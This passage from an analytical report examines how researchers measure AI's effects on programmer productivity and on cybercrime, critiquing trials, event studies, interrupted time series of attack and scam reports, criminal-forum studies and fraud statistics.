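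The trial's result would still be correct for the seven tasks she submitted. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is a more serious problem, because the two groups of tasks are then no longer alike. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If they gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Time also became harder to record, because developers worked on other things while an agent was running.

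An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts the trial's result for the kinds of tasks and developers it probably missed. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, the adjustment raises the estimated overall speedup from 6% to about 20%. The higher figure is an illustration rather than a best guess, but it shows that selection alone could hide most of the effect.

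Natural experiments avoid part of this problem because nobody has to agree to a launch or an outage, and GitHub's records include work that developers would have kept out of a trial. But the keenest users can still get around a ban or an outage. In a post about its survey of AI users, METR (2026) describes observational evidence as cheap and very broad, but typically subject to selection effects.

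Studies of adopters have the opposite selection effect from METR's trial, which lost people who were eager to use AI. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had just chosen to start. The average programmer's gain from agents probably lies between the two sets of results, which are far apart. METR's estimates are equivalent to 4% and 22% more tasks per hour, whereas adopters of interactive agents opened 65% more pull requests and made 109% more commits.

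The gap narrows for programmers who resemble METR's participants. Commits rose only 12% among the most active tenth of adopters, according to the calculation described earlier. But averaging individual percentage changes in the most active quarter gives 62%, so how closely the trial and the event study agree depends on which figure is the right comparison.

### Separating method from setting

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of programmers' productivity from 14 studies, converting each to Hedges' g, the difference between working with and without AI in standard deviations. The average was 0.33. It was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not statistically significant. Estimates from randomised and non-randomised studies did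 not differ significantly (p = 0.20).

Sorting the 14 studies by their features shows why the meta-analysis cannot support the conclusion that setting matters but method does not.

| Setting | Randomised | Not randomised | Measured time | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Company | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Open source | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every laboratory study was randomised and measured time, while three of the four open-source studies were not randomised and counted commits. A difference between laboratories and open-source projects could therefore come from the setting, the method or the outcome measured. Maier and colleagues warn that there may be too few studies to detect the effect of any one feature.

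Measuring effects in standard deviations can also exaggerate the gap between companies and laboratories. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, with a standard deviation of 1.49. A 26% increase is 0.22 pull requests, or 0.15 standard deviations. If everyone in a laboratory does the same task, which takes an hour on average with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a 26% saving is about 16 minutes, or 0.78 standard deviations. Similar percentage effects can therefore produce values of g that differ by about as much as the company and laboratory averages.

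Comparing studies that share a method and an outcome is more informative. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers were given the same complex task. AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The paper cites an earlier trial in which Copilot cut the time by 56%. That task was to write a very basic web server, and Becker and colleagues suspect that the AI had seen many similar examples in training. In METR's first trial, AI increased the time by 19%. All three trials randomised access to AI and measured time. Better models cannot explain the pattern, because the worst result came from the newest tools, so most of the spread must come from differences in the tasks and the people.

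The effect of newer tools is harder to isolate. Maier and colleagues found that the pooled effect stayed stable from 2022 to 2025, but it is premature to suggest, as they do, that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity. Six of the 14 studies tested Copilot, mostly early versions, and their search ended in December 2025. They also tracked a running average of all studies to date, which would change slowly even if the newest tools were much better. The increase in commits among early Claude Code users after Anthropic released a stronger model is better evidence because it was measured in the same people.

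### Time savings and pay in Denmark

A real gain on individual tasks may not show up in a worker's pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to administrative records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including teaching, marketing and IT support.

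Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, along with differences in employers' chatbot policies, to look for changes in earnings and recorded hours. They found none, and their confidence intervals excluded effects larger than 1%. The revised version of their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), also finds no effect two years after ChatGPT's launch, but it only excludes effects larger than 2%.

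A 3% saving is compatible with much larger effects in trials. If AI saves 20% of the time on tasks that fill 15% of the working week, it saves 3% of the week. Trials usually measure the time saved on specific tasks, while respondents to the Danish survey reported something closer to the saving across the whole week.

Pay records are a weak test of uplift. If employers passed on a third of a 3% gain, earnings would rise by 1%, which the revised estimates cannot rule out. Workers may also have spent the time they saved on other work, since the revised paper finds that employers reorganised jobs and added new tasks. The 3% figure depends on workers' own estimates, and developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed their work.

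### The designs side by side

The figures below are for programmers unless marked otherwise in the table. They cover different tools and outcomes, so ranking them by size would be misleading.

| Design | What it estimates | Typical size | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Time saved on a set task | 21% to 56% less time | Tasks may suit AI better than ordinary work |
| Company trial | Output gain for people who take up an offered tool | 26% more pull requests | Low take-up and noisy output |
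| Trial on developers' own tasks | Time saved on the tasks they submit | From 19% more time to 18% less | Missing enthusiasts and withheld tasks |
| Event study of adopters | Output gain for people who choose to start | 36% more commits with autocomplete, 109% with interactive agents | People adopt when they are about to be busy |
| Eligibility cut-off | Effect of free access near the cut-off | 5-point rise in coding's share of activity | Small first stage |
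| Launch | Change in a whole community or market | 15% fewer posts on Stack Overflow | Other events in the same months |
| Ban | Average effect on a country's users of losing access | From 6% less output to 5% more | Holidays, VPNs and unmeasured use |
| Outage | Loss over a few hours | 6% fewer trades by retail investors | Postponed work and rival tools |
| Administrative records | Change in pay and hours across occupations | No effect above 2% | Pay responds weakly to productivity |

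The trials and natural experiments agree most convincingly on who benefits. Less experienced or less active programmers gained more from autocomplete in both the Microsoft trial and the GitHub event study, and novices lost most in the longest study of Italy's ban. The difference in the trial is not significant by itself, and the shorter Italian study found the opposite. But the three studies that show this pattern have such different weaknesses that the same error is unlikely to explain it in all of them.

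Agreement about the size of the gain is much weaker. The company trials would have been consistent with any event study that found a 6% to 46% rise in pull requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias in a natural experiment, a trial would need a standard error of about 1.8 points, even if the natural experiment had no noise. With the same take-up and variation in output, that would require about 33 times as many developers, or roughly 160,000. Doubling the gap in use between the invited and uninvited groups would cut the number to about 40,000.

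## Cybercrime reports before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can compare estimates of AI's effect on programmers with the results of randomised trials, but they can't run such trials on working criminals. Luu and Samuel (2025) instead tested whether two large series of reported attacks and scams changed on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found a sudden rise in both. They argue that generative AI lets criminals work faster and lets less skilled people join them.

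### Two series of reports

The larger series comes from AbuseIPDB, a website where people who run servers report the internet addresses of machines that attack or spam them. Their security software can connect to the site directly. AbuseIPDB publishes only its most recent 30 days of data, so Luu and Samuel assembled a longer record from copies saved by the Internet Archive. It contains 464,190,074 reports over 95 weeks, from January 2022 to October 2023. About half of those weeks were before the launch.

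The other series contains 281,115 cryptocurrency scam reports from Chainabuse, a site that collects warnings about fraudulent websites and payment addresses. It runs from January 2021 to 10 October 2023 and covers 145 weeks, 100 of them before the launch.

Luu and Samuel fitted the interrupted time series regression described earlier to each set of weekly counts. They measured time from the start of the data, so β₀ is the level at the start of the series rather than at the launch. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

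| Weekly reports | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before the launch (β₁) | +14,110 (−454 to 28,700) | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.2) |
| Jump at the launch (β₂) | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change in the weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,961) | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |

### From coefficients to percentages

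The earlier trend in address reports would have reached 4,608,000 a week by the launch (3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110). A jump of 1,120,000 is 24% of that. For scams, the trend would have reached 950 a week (529 + 100 × 4.214), and a jump of 722 is 76% of that.

After the launch, the weekly trend in address reports fell by 16,670, from an increase of 14,110 per week to a very slight decline of 2,560. Luu and Samuel call this change trivial because it is small compared with the initial jump of 1.12 million, but over 47 weeks it adds up to about 783,000, or 70% of the jump. By the end of October 2023, the model's estimate is only about 6% above the old trend. The change in trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.079), so the effect may have faded less than this, but the model's estimates do not show a lasting 24% increase.

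By contrast, the weekly increase in scam reports rose from 4.2 to 14.4. After 45 weeks, the estimated excess was 722 + (45 × 10.178) = 1,180 reports a week. The old trend would have reached about 1,140 by then, so reports were roughly double the expected number.

The confidence intervals in the table are probably too narrow because counts in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar. Luu and Samuel therefore ran a second model that allows the effect of an unusual week to carry over into the next. It estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between consecutive weeks in both series. With that much correlation, an average of 95 weekly counts is about as precise as an average of 24 independent ones.

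In the second model, which also controls for the Bitcoin price, the jump in scam reports was still significant, but its interval widened to 58–1,342. The change in trend was no longer significant (p = 0.26), although the paper's summary still describes sustained growth. For address reports, all four coefficients are identical to those from the simple regression. Two different methods are unlikely to agree exactly, and the software may have stopped at its starting values, so this check adds little.

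### A jump before most people had the tool

If criminals took up ChatGPT as gradually as Stack Overflow's programmers did, attacks should have increased gradually too. For ChatGPT to explain the address reports, attackers would have had to increase their activity by a quarter almost at once. The effect would then have had to shrink while ChatGPT passed 100 million users and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4. The scam series fits gradual adoption better because it kept rising, but about 60% of its final excess was already present at the launch.

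The regression also doesn't establish exactly when the jump happened, because Luu and Samuel chose the date of the break. A sudden rise in October 2022 or January 2023 would also have produced a large β₂. Repeating the analysis with false launch dates, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for Reddit, would show how often the series jumps by this much for other reasons.

Seasonal changes are a particular problem for the address series. The weeks just after the launch on 30 November include the Christmas shopping season, and the series contains no earlier December for comparison.

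Luu and Samuel suggest that address reports drifted down because the public became more aware of AI scams and defensive software improved. Awareness does not stop a machine from trying passwords on a server. It can stop people from answering fraudulent messages, so it should have reduced successful scams on Chainabuse, but reports there kept rising. People who have read about AI scams may also be more likely to report one, which would raise the count without any increase in crime. Similarly, better software could block more attacks but also detect and report more of them.

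Luu and Samuel also had no comparison series. They acknowledge that their data may leave out other causes and say that a control series would strengthen the design.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Many customers could not withdraw their money, which made them obvious targets for fraudsters offering to recover it. In *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds*, Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues (2024) classified 2,319 cryptocurrency complaints made to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. Fund-recovery scams had the highest median loss of any type, at $1,700 per report.

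The bankruptcy may also have prompted people to report older losses. Fewer than three of the weeks it could have affected came before the break and more than 40 came after it, so most of any increase would appear in the regression as an effect of ChatGPT.

Luu and Samuel control for cryptocurrency market conditions only through the price of Bitcoin. They reason that high prices attract both criminals and inexperienced buyers. Adding the price reduced the estimated jump only slightly, from 722 to 700. The price coefficient was −0.0065 reports per dollar and not statistically significant. Bitcoin lost roughly $5,000 in the week FTX failed, which by this estimate would account for about 33 extra reports.

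This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that a price boom caused the rise, but it does not rule out FTX's collapse as a cause. Bitcoin recovered its November losses within about two months, while FTX's customers were still waiting for their money. A control based on the price would therefore not capture the disruption that continued after Bitcoin recovered.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of the amount of money stolen. Luu and Samuel's fitted line rises by about a third between 2021 and the months of 2022 before the launch. But Risky Biz News reported that, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, the volume of cryptocurrency scams fell in 2022, partly because the market collapsed.

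### Changes in who was reporting

TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022) dates Chainabuse's public launch to 18 May 2022, when the site held hundreds of reports. Luu and Samuel's series begins 16 months earlier and averages more than 600 reports a week in 2021, so most of the early reports must have come from somewhere else.

The most likely source is BitcoinAbuse, an older site that began redirecting its users to Chainabuse in June 2023. On 11 October 2023, the day after the series ends, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined the two sites' past reports. It also announced 17 new partners, including digital wallets whose users could report scams from inside the app. According to the company's documentation, reports come from detection firms and investigators as well as victims. A single firm could add many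 reports at once.

A growing website can produce a jump in this kind of regression even if nothing changes at the break. Suppose an older site receives a steady 900 reports a week, and a new one opens in week 72 and receives 15 more reports each week than the week before. The combined count keeps rising at the same rate when ChatGPT launches in week 100. But a straight line fitted to the first 100 weeks is too shallow, because it averages a long flat stretch with a short climb. At the launch, the line is about 220 reports below the real count, so the regression shows a jump of that size, and the weekly trend appears to rise by 12. Steady growth like this would not account for all 722 reports, but faster growth in late 2022 that later slowed could account for more.

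BitcoinAbuse's own record shows no such surge. Gomez and colleagues collected part of its database and estimated what share of each year's reports they had. Dividing the number they collected by that share gives approximate yearly totals.

| Period | Reports to BitcoinAbuse | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77,000 | 1,480 |
| 2020 | 103,000 | 1,960 |
| 2021 | 54,000 | 1,040 |
| 2022 | 67,000 | 1,280 |
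| January to early June 2023 | 14,000 | 630 |

Reports to BitcoinAbuse halved in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Some people had probably moved to Chainabuse, which would explain part of the increase there. BitcoinAbuse's annual total had also risen by a third in 2020 and fallen by almost half in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The site did not check submissions, and Gomez and colleagues found that spam and other irrelevant posts dominated three of its six categories.

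Luu and Samuel's figures are also inconsistent. A regression of this form should reproduce the total number of reports in the data, which is 281,115, but its fitted counts for the 145 weeks sum to only about 164,000. The paper does not explain the difference. The fitted total for 2021 is about 33,000, well below the 54,000 reports that BitcoinAbuse alone received that year. If the weekly series is missing mostly older reports, the paper overstates the increase after the launch.

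The address series could have similar problems. If every attacking machine tried all the servers it could find, and the number of servers sending reports to AbuseIPDB grew by 24%, reports would grow by about 24% even with no new attackers. Luu and Samuel did not adjust for the number of people or systems reporting.

Gaps in the archive could also create a jump in reports by themselves if they were more common before the launch. Each saved copy covers 30 days, so if six weeks pass between copies, about 12 days are lost. A week with three missing days would show 43% fewer reports than it should. The paper does not say how many days were missing or how Luu and Samuel handled them.

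### The 1,265% rise in phishing

SlashNext, a company that sold protection against phishing (the use of deceptive messages to steal money or passwords), reported a much larger figure. According to Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023), the company said in its annual report that phishing emails had risen 1,265% since ChatGPT's release, and phishing for login details 967%. SlashNext's chief executive said the timing was "not a coincidence". Security Boulevard went further in its headline, saying that ChatGPT had led to the increase.

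A rise of 1,265% means nearly 14 times as many emails. SlashNext based its report on billions of threats from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023, including emails, links, attachments and text messages. It also surveyed more than 300 security professionals and looked at criminal activity on the dark web. The count depends on which messages the company could see and which of those its software recognised as malicious, so the report doesn't measure how many phishing emails criminals sent worldwide.

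For example, if the number of protected inboxes tripled and the software caught twice the share of phishing, detections would rise sixfold even if each inbox received the same amount of phishing as before. A further rise of about 2.3-fold in phishing per inbox would bring the total to 13.65 times its old level. Security Boulevard does not report how many inboxes SlashNext monitored or whether its detection methods changed.

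Also, the period includes at most two months before ChatGPT's launch, which is too short to show whether phishing was already growing. The units are unclear too. The report gives an average of 31,000 threats a day in 2023, or about 11 million a year, so the "billions" must refer to something else.

Criminals could use ChatGPT to write phishing emails, and an IBM experiment cited in the article found ChatGPT's emails almost as convincing as those written by people. But the experiment did not measure how many phishing emails criminals sent. The 1,265% figure is not a reliable estimate of misuse uplift.

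### How the Cambridge team sampled criminal forums

Attack counts don't show who used AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for evidence of AI use in CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The title refers to two possible futures: one in which AI agents let a single person do what now takes a criminal gang, and another in which chatbots help with coding but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

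They searched for AI-related words and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. The search was deliberately broad and included terms such as "model" and "prompt", which people also use when they are not talking about AI, so the total is not a count of discussions about AI.

The researchers then chose 3,203 threads to analyse closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics found by a program that groups similar threads. They used an AI model, run on their own computers, to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about "vibe coding", meaning describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

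About 80% of the threads the AI model selected were relevant, but it nearly always labeled them incorrectly. Its count of 106 threads describing a barrier that AI had helped someone overcome is therefore not reliable. Its selections also underrepresented uses of AI unrelated to coding, which were much more common in the random samples.

About four fifths of the threads analysed closely came from a search for people using AI to code, so examples of newcomers building working attack tools should have been easier to find than in a random sample. This bias makes the lack of evidence for AI-assisted hacking more persuasive.

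### What forum members used AI for

Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little evidence that it had turned unskilled people into capable hackers. Sellers advertised "dark AI" products such as WormGPT as chatbots without safety rules. Members often asked for free access to these products but rarely described doing anything useful with them. People claiming to be the developers of one such product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results by jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its rules).

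Jailbreaking the main commercial models also became harder. From late 2024, members complained that most methods worked for only a few days or a week. Open models that run on a user's own computer were easier to manipulate, but members found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safety measures were creating real obstacles for beginners.

People who could already program found chatbots helpful, mostly for ordinary tasks. One forum member had tried ten scripts for downloading and sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Others warned that a user needs to understand code to notice when the AI has broken something. The researchers saw no credible account of AI finding a new security flaw or substantially improving malicious software. The forums already offered ready-made attack scripts, which reduced beginners' need for AI.

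AI had a greater effect on schemes that earn very little from each target and depend on volume. Members used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, run social media bots and write cheap e-books. Some used it in romance scams. One described answering victims in a cloned voice and occasionally faking a live video to convince them that the person in the photographs was real. One seller offered AI-generated nude images of real women for $1 each.

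Even these schemes took a lot of human work, and AI sometimes made them less profitable. Members who made money from search traffic complained that chatbots and Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Romance scammers thought potential victims had become more suspicious or were talking to chatbots instead. Scammers could therefore send more messages but earn less from each one.

### Adoption in 2026

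The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads. From January 2026 they saw widespread adoption of Anthropic's Claude for coding, much as in legitimate software companies. Most of the work was still general programming for criminal businesses rather than new kinds of attack. Newcomers complained that they could not get useful results without expertise, and many people finished an AI-assisted project but could not make money from it. Members also discussed AI agents, mainly for routine administration and running bots.

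Forum discussions can leave out important uses of AI, because people with profitable methods have a reason to keep them quiet, and organised fraud groups and government hackers have little need to discuss their work there. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data reveal little about professional fraud. They argue that if AI were giving ordinary members large gains, others would be selling guides and tools based on it, as happened with earlier criminal services. This is a good argument about forum members, but it is weak evidence about groups that never relied on the forums.

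The thread counts are also likely to be too low, because the grouping program assigned no subject to 43.7% of threads from a set of AI-themed boards. No AI-related subject reached 100 threads in a month, but if the program missed the same share elsewhere, a count of 100 would correspond to about 178 actual threads.

Company reports support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the people OpenAI banned, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, were repeatedly adding AI to existing ways of working rather than building new ones. The report covers only misuse that OpenAI detected on its own services, but this includes organised groups that may be absent from the forums. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) also found that criminals mainly used AI to speed up routine tasks. Rapid7 sells security services, so it has little reason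 to play down the threat.

These findings make ChatGPT a more plausible cause of some of the extra scam reports than of the jump in malicious addresses. Forum members did use AI for tasks such as writing messages and running fake accounts. The attacks that servers report automatically, such as password guessing, already ran on simple scripts. Criminals also began using AI widely for coding more than three years after November 2022, so this use cannot explain a jump that month.

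## Why misuse is harder to measure than productivity

Researchers can follow a programmer's GitHub account before and after its owner gains or loses an AI tool. For fraud, they usually have only a count of crimes, with no record of who committed them, where, or with what tools, as in the comparison of attack and scam reports before and after ChatGPT's launch. These gaps can hide a real effect of AI, and some can also create a false one.

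| Obstacle | How it can hide a real effect | How it can create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders live in other countries | A national ban leaves most of them with access | The ban may cut off only the victims' defenders |
| Offenders get round blocks | Their use hardly changes | Unlikely to |
| Reporting and detection change | Victims report less, or filters miss more | Publicity, new forms and better sensors raise the count |
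| Defenders use AI too | Better defences cancel attackers' gains | Companies' own AI systems give attackers new targets |
| Use spreads gradually | Little changes near the launch date | Some model launch is close to any jump in crime |
| Serious events are rare | The count is too small to show a change | A chance cluster looks like a trend |

### Offenders in one country, victims in another

Agencies usually count cybercrime where the victim lives. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $7.2 billion in losses that Americans reported from cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. Criminal groups based in Southeast Asia ran most of these scams. A US ban on a chatbot would not affect those groups' access. A ban in Cambodia might, but any effect would appear in American crime figures.

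This adds another factor to the dilution formula. Suppose that people in Italy commit 20% of the fraud against Italians, that 30% of these fraudsters use a chatbot, that a ban stops half of those users, and that each user who loses access commits 20% less fraud. Fraud against Italians then falls by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 20% = 0.6%, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

The estimate could even have the wrong sign. A ban also blocks the chatbot for the banks and security companies that protect people in the country. If those companies relied on it while four fifths of the offenders still had access, fraud would rise during the ban, and a researcher might conclude that criminals do better without AI.

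### Blocks that offenders can avoid

Many ordinary users bypassed the blocks in Italy and elsewhere, and people who make a living from fraud have more reason to try. They can also download models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are available, and these keep working on their own computers during a ban or outage.

A ChatGPT outage would still leave fraudsters with downloadable models, which may be the ones that help them most. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested 14 text models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Its paper, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, rates 88.5% of the responses as low in practical usefulness. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and almost all of those came from downloadable models with weakened or missing safeguards.

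Crime might not change during such an outage, even if AI in general helps fraudsters a lot. But Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mostly adopted mainstream products, so some offenders would lose access to a tool they use.

### Changes in reporting and detection

Most victims of fraud never report it. *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, a summary of official figures for the year to March 2025, puts the share of frauds that victims reported to the authorities at 12.5%. If that share rose to 13.75%, reports would rise by 10% even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

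The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives four counts of fraud in England and Wales for the year to June 2026. Partway through that year, in December 2025, Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud as the national reporting service.

| Source of the count | Fraud cases or reports | Change in a year | Known change in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime survey of the public | 4.5 million | +11% | None |
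| Victims' reports to Report Fraud | 348,944 | +15% | New reporting system |
| Referrals from Cifas, an industry body | 405,990 | +8% | New reporting system |
| Referrals from UK Finance, the banks' trade body | About 1 million | +79% | More engagement with its members |

The survey is the most reliable of the four because interviewers ask a sample of people about their experiences, including any they did not report to the police. The rise in UK Finance's referrals was seven times as large.

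In the previous year, police figures were misleading in the opposite direction. The survey estimate of fraud rose 31% in the year to March 2025, while ONS reported that offences recorded by Action Fraud fell 4%. A study based on police reports would have missed this large increase. The published police data also have a gap, because ONS left recorded fraud out of one bulletin while the police aligned data from the old and new systems.

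The effect of the new reporting system is clearest for hacked email and social media accounts. According to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*, the number of victims reporting a financial loss rose from 226 to 2,325 in the year to March 2026. The police received 92% of these reports in the second half of the year, which overlapped with the move to the new system. Over the same year, reports of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) fell 25% to 323. The police warned that this fall may reflect less reporting rather than fewer attacks. The UK's data protection regulator recorded 452 data breaches involving ransomware in nine months of 2025, though it counts breaches rather than crimes.

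Publicity can also raise the number of reports. Reports of romance fraud in the UK rose 29% in 2025, and police partly attributed the rise to victims' growing awareness and confidence, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year*. Better detection has a similar effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* describes a 69% rise in cases of money muling, in which people let criminals move money through their accounts. Improved detection and a new filing category account for part of the rise.

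AI can also make detection worse. Hughes and colleagues note that security software often recognises mass-produced scams by their repeated wording. AI can write each message differently, so more messages may get past the filters. If criminals double their output from 1,000 messages to 2,000 while the share that filters catch falls from 80% to 40%, the filters record 800 in both cases.

Counting only the crimes in which victims mention AI does not solve the problem. City of London Police said such reports rose from 193 to 956 in the year to March 2026, but the reporting system changed during that year and the public had heard more about AI scams. The FBI first recorded AI as a category in 2025, when it appeared in 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total), so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

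Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025, including $632 million in complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI takes the difference as evidence that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That is probably true, but many of the other scams may not have used AI, and the complaints cannot show how many did.

### Attacker uplift and net harm

Banks, mail providers and software companies have access to the same AI tools as criminals, and many of the capabilities that help attackers can also strengthen defences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but its exact effect on their frequency is unknown.

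*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines one part of attackers' gain, called volume uplift, as the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) / (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI)

Suppose AI brings in 25% more attackers and doubles the number of attempts each one makes. Volume uplift is then 1.25 × 2 = 2.5. Suppose also that defenders' AI reduces the share of attempts that succeed from 1% to 0.4%.

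| Who has AI | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 40 | 1% | 400 |
| Attackers only | 1,250 | 80 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Defenders only | 1,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 160 |
| Both | 1,250 | 80 | 0.4% | 400 |

A study comparing a world without AI to one where attackers and defenders both had it would find 400 successful attacks in each. The net effect on harm is zero, but AI still makes attackers 2.5 times as productive, so taking it away from them alone would prevent 240 of the 400 attacks.

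Net harm matters most when a company or government is deciding whether to give everyone access to a model, because defenders would benefit too. Attacker uplift matters more when the decision is whether to add safeguards, ban suspicious accounts or give defenders access first. A flat crime count would support giving everyone access, but it would not show that safeguards are unnecessary.

Even net harm includes more than successful attacks. If companies spend twice as much on security to keep the number of successful attacks at 400, the extra spending is a cost of AI misuse that crime statistics leave out.

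The result also depends on the length of the study. If defenders take a year to catch up, the rate of successful attacks is 1,000 during that year and then returns to 400. A study of the first few months would mostly measure attacker uplift, while a longer one would come closer to measuring net harm.

AI can also increase harm without helping attackers directly. Hughes and colleagues describe how attackers can trick companies' chatbots into revealing data, and how AI-written code may contain new security flaws. An attacker using ten-year-old methods could succeed more often against such targets. It would be wrong to count the resulting increase in harm as uplift from attackers' own use of AI.

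Incident records rarely separate these explanations. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most successful attacks in the UK in the year to August 2026 still relied on known software flaws, stolen login details or deception. Those methods can leave much the same traces whether or not the attacker used AI. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, which he attributes to old flaws becoming discoverable rather than to new kinds of attack. If the rise comes, the number of incidents will show how many of those flaws attackers exploited before anyone fixed them, but not how much AI helped either side.

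### Why a launch date is a poor marker

ChatGPT's launch was unusual because few people had used anything like it before. Companies now release capable models every few weeks, and offenders adopt them at different times.

Suppose the share of offenders using AI grows steadily from zero to 40% over the 100 weeks after a launch, and each user commits 50% more crime. By the end, crime is 20% higher. But in the first eight weeks, an average of only 1.6% of offenders use AI, so crime is just 0.8% above its old level. A study comparing the eight weeks before the launch with the eight weeks after would miss nearly all of the eventual effect.

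If researchers study a later model instead, AI-assisted crime is already growing by the time it launches. An interrupted time series would then count that growth as part of the pre-launch trend.

Frequent launches also make false positives more likely. If a notable model comes out every three weeks, no date is more than 11 days from a launch, so any sudden rise in crime will fall close to one that could be blamed for it. If a researcher tested all 17 launches in a year and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level would be 58% (1 − 0.95¹⁷), even if no launch had any effect.

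A model launched in the summer of 2026 could appear to have either doubled or halved New Zealand's reported losses from cyber incidents, depending on the comparison quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, losses more than doubled from the previous quarter to NZ$5.9 million, and incident reports to the country's cyber security agency rose 50% to 1,694, according to News Wire's *NZ cyber incidents hit two-year high as losses double, NCSC* (2026). But losses in the same quarter of 2025 were NZ$12.4 million, according to the New Zealand NCSC's *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*.

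Surveys aren't affected by changes in reporting, but they make it even harder to date an effect. The English and Welsh survey asks people about the previous 12 months, so interviews between July 2025 and June 2026 cover crimes from July 2024 to May 2026. If fraud had risen permanently by 20% on 1 July 2025, less than half of the months covered would have come after the rise, so the survey would have shown an increase of about 9%.

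### How many events a study needs

Even with perfect reporting and a clear date, a study of rare crimes may have too little statistical power. In the easiest case, the events are independent and the researcher knows exactly the expected number without AI, λ. The count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average. To detect an increase from λ to kλ, the gap between the two square roots must therefore be about (1.645 + 0.842)/2. The first number limits false positives to 5% in a one-sided test, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. Solving for λ gives

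λ = [(1.645 + 0.842) / (2(√k − 1))]²

λ is about 9 for a doubling (k = 2) and about 650 for a 10% rise (k = 1.1), so detecting the smaller effect takes about 72 times as many events.

In practice the researcher has to estimate the baseline. If the estimate comes from an earlier period of the same length, the required number of expected events doubles, to about 18 and 1,300 in each period.

For frequent crimes such as fraud, the main difficulty is bias rather than random variation. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, enough in principle to detect a rise of 0.25%. But a small change in victims' willingness to report would move the total by more than that, and collecting another million complaints would not correct this bias.

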